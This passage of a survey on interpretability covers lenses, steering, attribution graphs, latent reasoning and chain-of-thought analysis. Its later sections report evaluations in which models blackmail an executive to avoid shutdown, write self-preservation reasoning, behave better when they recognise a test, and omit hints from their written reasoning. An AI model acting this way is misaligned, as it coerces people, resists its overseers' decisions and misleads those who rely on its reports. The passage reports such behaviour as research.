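For example, if a move with probability 0.7 raises king safety by 10 points and another with probability 0.3 lowers it by 20, the preference is 7 − 6 = 1. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the preference rose through the late layers for moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and fell for attacking moves.

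The team then computed how a small change to the hidden state would alter each preference in the final output. They averaged the results over positions and squares to get one steering direction per measure and layer. The best setting made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats. After layer 13, it added to every square a vector half as long as a typical activation vector.

This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the setting. The network had originally failed every puzzle in that set, so steering could not cause any losses there. The general set gives a better idea of the overall effect. Steering solved 519 puzzles that the network had failed and lost 129 that it had solved, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The safety directions did substantially better than 50 random directions, even though the team chose the best strength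 for each random direction in the same way.

Successful steering doesn't show that a preference for safety caused the errors. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards aggressive play should help, whatever caused the error. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, and it can't have worked there by restoring an earlier solution.

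Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their directions simply promoted certain types of move. Across 31 measures, those that best distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves from the alternatives tended to steer better. The correlation was 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the overall solve rate. But all four safety measures worked better than this relationship predicted, though the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly.

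Steering much earlier, after layer 2, gave more direct evidence about the last layer. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and in these the solution's probability stayed close to its usual path through the middle layers. About three-quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer, so early steering seems to work mainly by weakening the late reversal.

Given these results, a late preference for safe play is a good explanation for the lost solutions, but the team acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly how the network implements this preference. A more direct test would remove the safety direction from what the last feed-forward step adds, without pushing the network towards attack. If that direction causes the error, removing it should restore more solutions than removing random directions of the same size.

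### A failed search and an overruled one

If the look-ahead had failed, the winning continuation would be missing or wrong in the hidden states, and cutting the look-ahead weight would have little effect on the solution. If later layers had outweighed a successful look-ahead, the continuation would be present and would support the correct move until then. The puzzles in which cutting the weight displaces the solution after layer 13 fit the second explanation. A capture that happens to be correct at layer 0 fits neither, because the network need not have searched to find it.

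Leela's separate value output, which predicts the result of the game, complicates the claim that the network had solved these puzzles internally. On forgotten puzzles, it gives an average win probability of only 21.6%. In the queen puzzle, it gives 1.4% before the correct move, even though mate is two moves away, and 99.8% after it.

Sandmann and colleagues reply that the value output predicts the result of the network's own style of play. They averaged its estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and got 23.0%, close to the 21.6% it gives for the original position. The value should therefore be low when the policy probably won't play the winning move. This explains why the two outputs agree, but it leaves open whether the network ever represented the position as won. The evidence supports the claim that look-ahead favoured the right move,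 but not the stronger claim that the network had worked out the win.

The team also considered whether training had taught Leela to prefer the quiet moves. The policy is trained to match how often the search program visits each move, so they ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play the winning move. The preference for safety probably comes from more ordinary positions, where playing safe is usually right.

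The last layer also corrects more answers than it spoils. Playing the move read out from layer 13 would solve 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 that the full network solves.

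## Language models: reading the steps between prompt and answer

A language model works on a row of tokens that gets longer as it writes, unlike Leela, which works on the same 64 squares from its first layer to its last. The picture of a language model's run is therefore a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell stands for one hidden state. Researchers usually label the cell with the top word from a readout of that state, or colour it by how highly a chosen word ranks in the readout.

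HRM overwrites the same states at every iteration, so a digit that disappears from its series of Sudoku boards may have gone from the network too. In a language model, nothing overwrites a finished cell of this grid. Each cell takes in the one directly below it and, through attention, the ones to the left of that, so information travels only up and to the right. If "Paris" ranks first halfway up one column and has disappeared by the top, the state halfway up still exists, and a token that the model writes fifty words later can draw on it.

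The number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in a row before it produces a token. A longer chain of steps has to continue through the tokens it produces.

### A lens that skips to the answer

The logit lens often prints nonsense in the lower rows of the grid. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried to fix this with the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

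Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The lens then produces sensible words at lower layers, but training also rewards it for predicting the answer before the model has computed it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. On one question, the model had to work out that the subject was Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about a third of the way up the layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers. In the bottom third, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same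 for every prompt.

Sandmann and colleagues avoided trained lenses on Leela because of this problem. It also makes the tuned lens a poor way to find a candidate that appears in a model's intermediate layers but not in its output.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published an alternative called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It asks what a small change to a hidden state would usually do to the model's output. For one token in one text, they calculate how a tiny nudge to the state at layer $\ell$ would move the final state, both at that token and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. They average it over token positions and 1,000 text samples, and use the result in place of all the remaining layers:

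$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \geq t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

The toy network shows what the extra matrix does. On the input (1, 2), its layer 1 state was (3, 1), and applying the final comparison directly to that state wrongly gave "left". Layer 2 computes C = A − 2 × B and D = 0.5 × A + B, so the Jacobian has the rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (1, 2.5), for which the comparison correctly gives "right".

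Averaging makes the lens less exact. When C's sum is negative, C stays at zero and a small nudge has no effect, so its row becomes (0, 0). If that happened on half of all inputs, the averaged row would be (0.5, −1). The lens would still give "right" for the state (3, 1), with scores of 0.5 and 2.5. But for the input (4, 0), whose state is (8, 0), it would give a tie of (4, 4), while the network outputs "left".

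The team accepts this loss because it wants to know what a state generally makes the model likely to write, and a single text would confuse that with how the model happened to use the state in that text. Since later tokens count too, a word can rank highly even if the model isn't about to write it. The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding intermediate steps. On six sets of prompts where the team knew which unstated word the model needed, it recovered that word more reliably than the other two lenses in every set, although its lead over the logit lens on two-step questions was modest.

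### Sums, rhymes and near misses

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, however many layers a model has. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers, matching the order of the steps in the calculation. In patching experiments, the same depths were the ones that mattered.

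The pattern is less clear below layer 71, where all three numbers rise through the rankings together. The answer is therefore already rising before 42 reaches first place. The model may not yet have computed a number that ranks fairly high, so only the order in which numbers reach first place matches the order of the calculation.

The lens can also show computation unrelated to the text the model is writing. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" going from earlier to later layers, and then to the next piece of the word.

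None of these examples contains a failed attempt, but something closer to one appeared when the model had to count the characters in a 40-character line. The readout showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty", which look like rival estimates. But the J-lens also shows words that are merely related. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly all the words appeared in the readout within the first few items, including those the model had not yet reached. The other numbers could likewise have appeared because they are related to 40.

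In another test, the model had to decide whether to repeat an earlier choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the situation appeared strongly in the lens's readout. The model may have weighed the other one without the lens showing it.

### Swapping spider for ant

To test whether the model uses the words that the lens displays, the team exchanged them inside the hidden states. Each word has its own direction, which is a row of the matrix $W J_\ell$. If $V$ holds the directions for two words side by side, the amounts $c$ of each in the state are

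$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything else in it stays the same.

When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. After "spider" was swapped out, the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

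Exchanging the intermediate words took effect at an earlier depth than exchanging the two answers directly, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model still had to look up the answer. If the swap had worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained a little of "6", the team would have been inserting the answer itself, and both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

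Swapping France for China gives better evidence, because the same change altered the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, and no single ready-made answer would fit all three questions. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times when their strength was doubled. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present, especially with number words.

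A word can also appear clearly in the readout without affecting what the model does. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about as often during that task as during the others, so a picture of the run would have looked much the same whether or not the model was using the word.

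The lens reads only a small part of the hidden state, but that part has an outsized effect on the model's answers to two-step questions. For 90 such questions, the team used average activations, not the lens, to derive a direction for the unspoken word. They then split this direction into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the team kept the J-lens part at its normal value.

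### Limits of a list of words

The J-lens can show only concepts that fit into a single token. It showed the fragment "phot" for a question whose unstated step was "photosynthesis". A cell might list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but the lens can't show how the words relate to one another or mark a word as ruled out.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make sense of the words in some cells. They also don't know whether the bottom third of the layers lacks such content or the lens fails to read it. The Spanish test showed that some of the model's computation doesn't use the directions that the lens reads.

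*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, last over many tokens and stay consistent across texts. An idea that the model holds briefly in one context and then drops has few of these properties, so the lens could easily miss it.

### Replications and objections

The global workspace in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). It matters more here whether the lens finds steps that the model uses than whether the comparison holds.

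The fullest outside assessment comes from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, his contribution includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that the lens finds something significant. He thinks it is useful for finding the variables a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them. He also attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens.

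Nanda considered a rival explanation for the two-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction to produce "Paris", without first identifying France. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well. The difference in depth on Claude counts against this, but the two swaps had similar effects on some prompts in the replication.

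Nanda has more doubts about experiments that let the model write at length. In one, Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged situation in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never tried to in 180 runs, but when the team removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13 of 180. The team concluded that recognising the test had helped to prevent the blackmail. Nanda objects that the change may simply have stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, and what a model has written affects everything it writes next.

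He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, address a problem with swaps in general. When one part of a network sends a message to another, the message may contain a fact that the receiver combines with its own knowledge, or the finished answer, which the receiver only passes on. An ordinary swap often can't separate these, because both predict the same output. Their solution is to choose cases with three possible answers. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers take the message about the football from the second story, insert it into the first, and ask where the football is:

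| If the receiver | The answer is |
|---|---|
| ignores the message | room |
| passes on a finished answer | kitchen |
| combines "Bill" with its own facts | hospital |

In a small language model whose parts could communicate only through a shared channel, the third kind of answer appeared in 97% of cases with the swap and 0.4% without it. Two other models differed only in their training data. One passed on answers and the other combined facts, but accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both. He and Wu did not test the J-lens itself, but the spider question has the weakness they describe, because "ant" and a hidden "6" predict the same answer.

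Pictures made with the lens can mislead when a model reuses its layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) built several lenses for such a model, each aimed at a different depth. The number of active words seemed to rise steadily over the loops, but this may not mean that the model was accumulating ideas. The later snapshots were also closer to the depth at which their lens was aimed, and that alone can raise the count.

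### Attribution graphs

The J-lens shows what is present in each cell. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the contents of some cells contributed to those of others, and finally to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawn using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

A language model's layers have the same attention and feed-forward steps as Leela's, with tokens in place of squares. The researchers first build a substitute model by replacing the feed-forward steps with a cross-layer transcoder, which they train to give the same results with few features active at a time. A feature is a unit that responds to something a person can often name, such as Texas. Each feature takes the hidden state at one layer as input and can add to the results of that layer and all later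 ones.

They then run one prompt. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run and hold them constant, and they add correction terms wherever the substitute gives a different result from the original. Under these conditions, each feature's direct effect on another is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the total weight along the direct paths to feature $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the arrow between them has the strength

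$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The full graph has too many arrows to read, so a pruning step estimates how much each feature contributes to the output, directly and indirectly, and removes the features that contribute least. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas. The Texas features, combined with features that promote the name of a capital, made the output "Austin" more likely. A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a direct association as well as the two-step route.

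Pruning can remove a highly active feature if it doesn't contribute to the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the feature for saying "Austin" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from Texas, 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the capital features and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from Dallas, for a total of 5.5. A feature for Houston has an activation of 6, higher than any of the others, but pruning removes it because its weight towards everything that leads to the answer is zero. If the model had briefly treated Houston as a candidate, the finished graph would not show it. A runner-up appears only if it affected the result, for example by reducing support for the answer, or if it was likely enough as an output for the researchers to trace it too.

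Because the graph describes a substitute model, the team checked it by intervening on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

The rhyming poem is the best example of a visible alternative. The model was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it ended in "green". Since "habit" was already active and replaced "rabbit" when "rabbit" was suppressed, it was probably a real candidate. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing both words led to a third rhyme and suppressing "habit" alone left the line unchanged.

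Gurnee and colleagues later found similar planning in Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens. The model planned to end a line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information moved from an earlier token to a later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier token.

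### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Each time a model writes a token, it picks one word and discards whatever else the final hidden state represented, including any alternatives. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a way of training a model to reason without making that choice at each step. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, as if it were a word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the procedure as

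$$h_t = F(E(x),\, e_{1:t}), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $E(x)$ holds the vectors for the prompt's tokens, $e_{1:t}$ holds the vectors fed back so far, and $F$ is the model, with its output taken at the last position. The function $g$ either leaves the hidden state as it is or applies a learned change. After a set number of these hidden steps, the model writes its answer in words. Each step is a pass through all the layers, so it appears on the grid as a column with no word at the bottom.

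Nobody can read such a column directly, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that training does not directly specify what the vectors should contain. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which gives the vectors more guidance by training a model to match some of its hidden states to those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

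Hao and colleagues thought that Coconut's vectors represented several branches of reasoning at once. They tested this on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with chains of statements about made-up categories, such as "every zog is a blit". They let the model take one or two hidden steps, then made it continue in words and measured the probability of each possible next category. The probability was spread over several categories after one step and more concentrated after two. They compared this pattern to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

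A spread of probabilities like this does not show that the model is searching. If three categories have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the model may be following all three, or it may already have the answer and be unsure only which sentence should come next. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) supports the second reading. It found that Coconut settled on its final answer early on ProsQA and could solve the puzzles with no reasoning steps. The paper attributes the apparent tree to Hao and colleagues having the model continue its reasoning in words, as it had been trained to do, instead of giving its answer.

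*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) set out to test the search claim on Coconut and found that the model had learned to answer when it reached the marker for the end of the hidden steps. It often answered immediately, whether or not it had done enough reasoning. The researchers had to modify the model before they could study the branches systematically, and the change also improved its accuracy considerably.

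These results fit a wider pattern. The current version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites 2026 work by Aswal and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues as finding that hidden steps often do not cause the answers that follow. If removing the steps leaves the answer unchanged, even an accurate picture of the branches inside them may not show how the model reached that answer.

That doesn't hold for every model or task. On GSM8k-Aug, a set of school maths problems, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that the hidden vectors encoded reasoning steps, which became visible when the vectors were converted to words. It also cites concurrent work on ProsQA in which models trained from scratch to reason in vectors searched breadth-first in parallel, while models that had first learned to reason in words did not. Coconut's apparent branches may therefore depend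 on how a model was trained, so finding them in one model is weak evidence that another has them.

He and Wu's three-answer design could be adapted to test this. A researcher would take a hidden vector from one puzzle and insert it into another. They would choose the puzzles so that the model would give a different answer depending on whether it ignored the vector, copied the first puzzle's answer or continued the second puzzle from the inserted category. To test whether a losing branch had been a real alternative, they would remove the leading category from the vector and see whether the runner-up replaced it, as "habit" replaced "rabbit".

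## Written reasoning: mapping its branches and abandoned attempts

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. This working, usually called a chain of thought, is in plain words rather than hidden vectors like Coconut's, so readers can mark its abandoned attempts directly.

When a model abandons an attempt, the text of that attempt stays in its input and can still affect the answer. Several teams have mapped these branches and measured their effect on the answer. They draw the maps from the text, so what the maps show depends on how much of the computation the text contains.

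### Counting abandoned steps

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected working from ten reasoning models on competition maths and on science questions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each text into a graph, with a node for each step and a separate colour for steps in attempts that the model gave up. They then computed the share of abandoned steps:

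$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{failed nodes}}{\text{all nodes}}$$

If a model spends three steps on a factorisation, drops it and reaches an answer in nine more steps, the share of steps in failed attempts is 3/12, or 0.25. "Failed" means only that the model abandoned the attempt, so a run that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning any attempt scores 0.

Hard questions produce more abandoned attempts and more wrong answers, so the two could be correlated even if abandoned attempts don't affect correctness. To account for this, the team generated 16 runs per question and compared each run only with others on the same question. In all ten models and both subjects, runs with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often correct. Shorter runs and runs with less rechecking also tended to do better, but less consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did better in maths when it rechecked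 more.

The share can also help choose between finished runs. Feng and colleagues generated 64 runs for each of 30 problems from a 2025 maths competition and kept the run with the smallest share, which raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random pick. They count this as causal evidence, but choosing a run doesn't change what happened in it. Any reliable sign of a good run would raise accuracy in the same way, even if abandoned attempts did no harm.

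Their second experiment did change the text. They took 240 runs that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off just before or just after an abandoned branch, and let the model continue eight times from there. In a third version, they cut before the branch and added a short summary of it. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Text the model continued from | DeepSeek R1, first branch | DeepSeek R1, last branch | GPT-OSS 120B, first branch | GPT-OSS 120B, last branch |
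|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of the branch | 20.9 | 9.7 | 28.1 | 16.5 |
| Up to the start of the branch | 29.4 | 23.8 | 36.4 | 27.3 |
| Up to the start, plus a summary | 28.1 | 22.6 | 29.5 | 25.2 |

Removing the branch helped in every case. The team concluded that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes, but some of the gain probably has another cause.

All of these runs had ended in a wrong answer, and removing the branch also means stopping earlier. A longer stretch of a failed run contains more of whatever caused the error, whether or not that lies in the abandoned part. Removing an equally long stretch that the model had not abandoned would show how much of the gain comes from stopping earlier. The summaries provide mixed evidence about what causes the harm. A short note about the failed attempt lowered DeepSeek R1's score by only about one point, but for GPT-OSS, a note about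 the first failed attempt removed most of the gain.

### Distance to each answer

A graph of branches doesn't show which answer the model was leaning towards at each point. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, mapped this for multiple-choice questions. They split the working into sentences and defined state $s_i$ as the question plus the first $i$ sentences. At each state they read off the probability that the model would write each answer choice $c_j$ next, and turned it into a distance:

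$$d(s_i, c_j) = p(c_j \mid s_i)^{-1/|c_j|}$$

Here $|c_j|$ is the number of tokens in the choice. They then divided each distance by the sum over all choices.

Suppose a question has three choices. A and C are one token long, and B is two.

| Choice | Token probabilities | Probability of the choice | Distance | Distance ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.67 | 0.07 |
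| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20.00 | 0.85 |

B is the nearest choice, although the model is more likely to write A. The exponent averages over tokens, so long answers don't look distant just because they are long, but it can also change the order of the choices.

To draw the map, the team pooled the states from ten runs on each of 50 questions, always listing the distance to the correct answer first. t-SNE placed the states on a flat map with the answer choices as landmarks. States from runs that ended correctly are blue, and the rest are red. Separate maps for each fifth of the run show the states spreading out and then gathering near an answer. The gaps and cluster sizes are as unreliable as on the Atari maps, but each state here has only a few numbers, so researchers can check most of the patterns without the map.

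On the maps, wrong runs settled earlier than correct ones. To check this, the team measured the distance between each state and the end of the run, then fitted a constant percentage change per sentence. With Llama 3.1 70B and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the distance shrank by 2.5% per sentence in wrong runs and grew by 2.6% in correct ones. Over 13 sentences, that would bring a wrong run 28% closer to its end point and take a correct run 40% further away. Three other prompting methods gave differences in the same direction.

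Another of the study's findings is hard to reconcile with this. The answer choice nearest to each intermediate state matched the final answer more often in correct runs than in wrong ones. But if a run settles early on a wrong answer, the nearest choice should match that answer from then on.

The study's measure of uncertainty has a flaw too. It is the entropy of the normalised distances. Zhou and colleagues interpret a low value as a strong preference for one choice. In the example above, where the model is undecided between A and B, the entropy is 0.54. If the model were almost certain of A, with distances of 1, 50 and 50, the entropy would be 0.74. The measure can therefore rise as the model becomes more certain. In the team's plots, uncertainty mostly rises during the working. They attribute this to exploration, but the formula may be part of the reason.

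The distances also showed that in nine of 500 runs on algebra word problems, Llama 3.1 8B came close to the correct answer and then ended on a wrong one. In one problem, an appliance had a retail price 60% above its wholesale cost and sold for 20% below retail. The model correctly worked out and wrote down that it sold for 28% more than wholesale, but then matched this answer to the wrong letter, choosing option C, which was 36%.

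### A verifier built from the distances

Zhou and colleagues used the distances to train a verifier, a small program that estimates whether a run is correct. Training took only 20 questions per data set, and the verifier did not use the text itself. Its estimates were then used to weight each run's vote for an answer. With ten runs per question on the algebra problems, this raised accuracy by between zero and five percentage points, depending on the model and prompting method.

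The largest gain came on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. With up to 50 runs per question, ordinary voting levelled off at around 30%, while voting with the verifier passed 65%. But a coin toss would score 50%, and if every vote produced a yes or a no, reversing the answers from ordinary voting would score about 70%. The verifier may have learned mainly that the majority was usually wrong. That would still be useful, but it would make the gain much weaker evidence that the distances capture the quality of the reasoning.

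The method needs a list of possible answers. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. For open-ended maths problems, the team used a language model to generate three wrong answers per question, then filtered them by hand. If the reasoning being mapped includes an answer that isn't on the list, the map has no landmark for it.

### Finding the sentence that changed the outcome

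Distances to the answers can also miss a turning point. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In its 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and that calculation eventually led it to 19.

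In sentence 13, the model only announces the calculation, so making it answer right after that sentence doesn't show whether the sentence helps. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, where it could write something else. The chance of a correct answer was much higher with sentence 13 in place.

They define a sentence's importance by comparing the two sets of final answers:

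$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

$A$ stands for the answers when sentence $S_i$ is present, and $A'$ for the answers when the model writes a different sentence $T_i$ in its place. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean much the same as $S_i$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For example, if we count answers only as right or wrong, and 80% are right with the sentence and 30% without it, the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

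The team applied this to 20 runs by a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten maths problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When the team forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense because a plan can determine which calculation the model does next, and that calculation supplies the number.

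To link sentences, the team blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the change in each later one. In the binary example, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the later discovery that 19 and 20 conflicted, and to the explanation of the error. The links agreed only modestly with those from resampling (the average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart).

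Bogdan and colleagues also cite Venhoff and colleagues, who found directions in a model's activations that steer its planning and backtracking. These directions link backtracking in the written reasoning to the model's hidden states, but making a model backtrack more often does not show that it has detected a mistake. One test would be to plant an error in the reasoning and see whether activation along the backtracking direction is stronger after the error than after a correct step.

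### Sentences that come back

When a researcher removes an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few lines later, which makes the first mention look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the text. The paper studies four models in a blackmail scenario like the one Sonnet 4.5 faced, using runs that ended in blackmail.

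Some of these runs included sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations. These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their absence hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, with importance scores of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out the plan mattered more. This result doesn't rule out a motive that the model never wrote down.

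The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on where it came from. When the team inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the model's behaviour changed little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. If an edit doesn't change the answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the idea is unimportant, because the model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its reasoning.

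### Training on records of a search

Outsiders rarely know why a commercial reasoning model learned to backtrack where it does. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) controlled this by training small language models from scratch on two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The Sudoku grids had only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in.

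The researchers solved CountDown and Sudoku puzzles with a depth-first search program and wrote out its search as text, including the dead ends. They trained one model on these records and another on only the correct solutions. At test time, the first model wrote one long search, while the second made many short, independent attempts and succeeded if any was right. With equal computing power, the first model did worse than the second on CountDown but better on Sudoku.

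On CountDown, the backtracking model had learned the search program's weaknesses. The program solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and the model tended to make more mistakes on puzzles where the program had made more. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The model trained on solutions alone found most of its answers within ten attempts. On Sudoku, the search program solved nearly every puzzle, so its records were better examples to learn from. Backtracking also helped more when a solution required a longer series of choices.

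The backtracking model learned to reproduce the program's detours along with its solutions, so a dead end in its text may be copied and doesn't necessarily reflect difficulty with the puzzle. The text can also leave out work the model does. A model trained on CountDown records with one step of the search removed did about as well as the solutions-only model. It had apparently learned to do the missing step inside its layers.

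After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers instead of faithful copying, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of CountDown puzzles, more than the program it had learned from. Its search also became less like the program's. The solutions-only model improved to just over 40% on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones added little. These models were tiny and each was trained on only one type of puzzle, so the results may not carry over to large reasoning models.

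### Causes that the text leaves out

Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they usually test whether the text omits a known influence on the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changed the answer but the written reasoning didn't mention it, the reasoning had left out a cause. The study found that reasoning models sometimes leave out such hints.

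Macar and colleagues used a similar design to study how a hint affects a model's answer when the model doesn't mention it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish 100 times from each point.

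The more of the working Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many decisions about what to recall and when to turn back. However, they had chosen runs that ended on the hinted answer, and working that leads to an answer might push the model towards it even if the run had no hint. Copying text from unhinted runs that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise comes from the hint.

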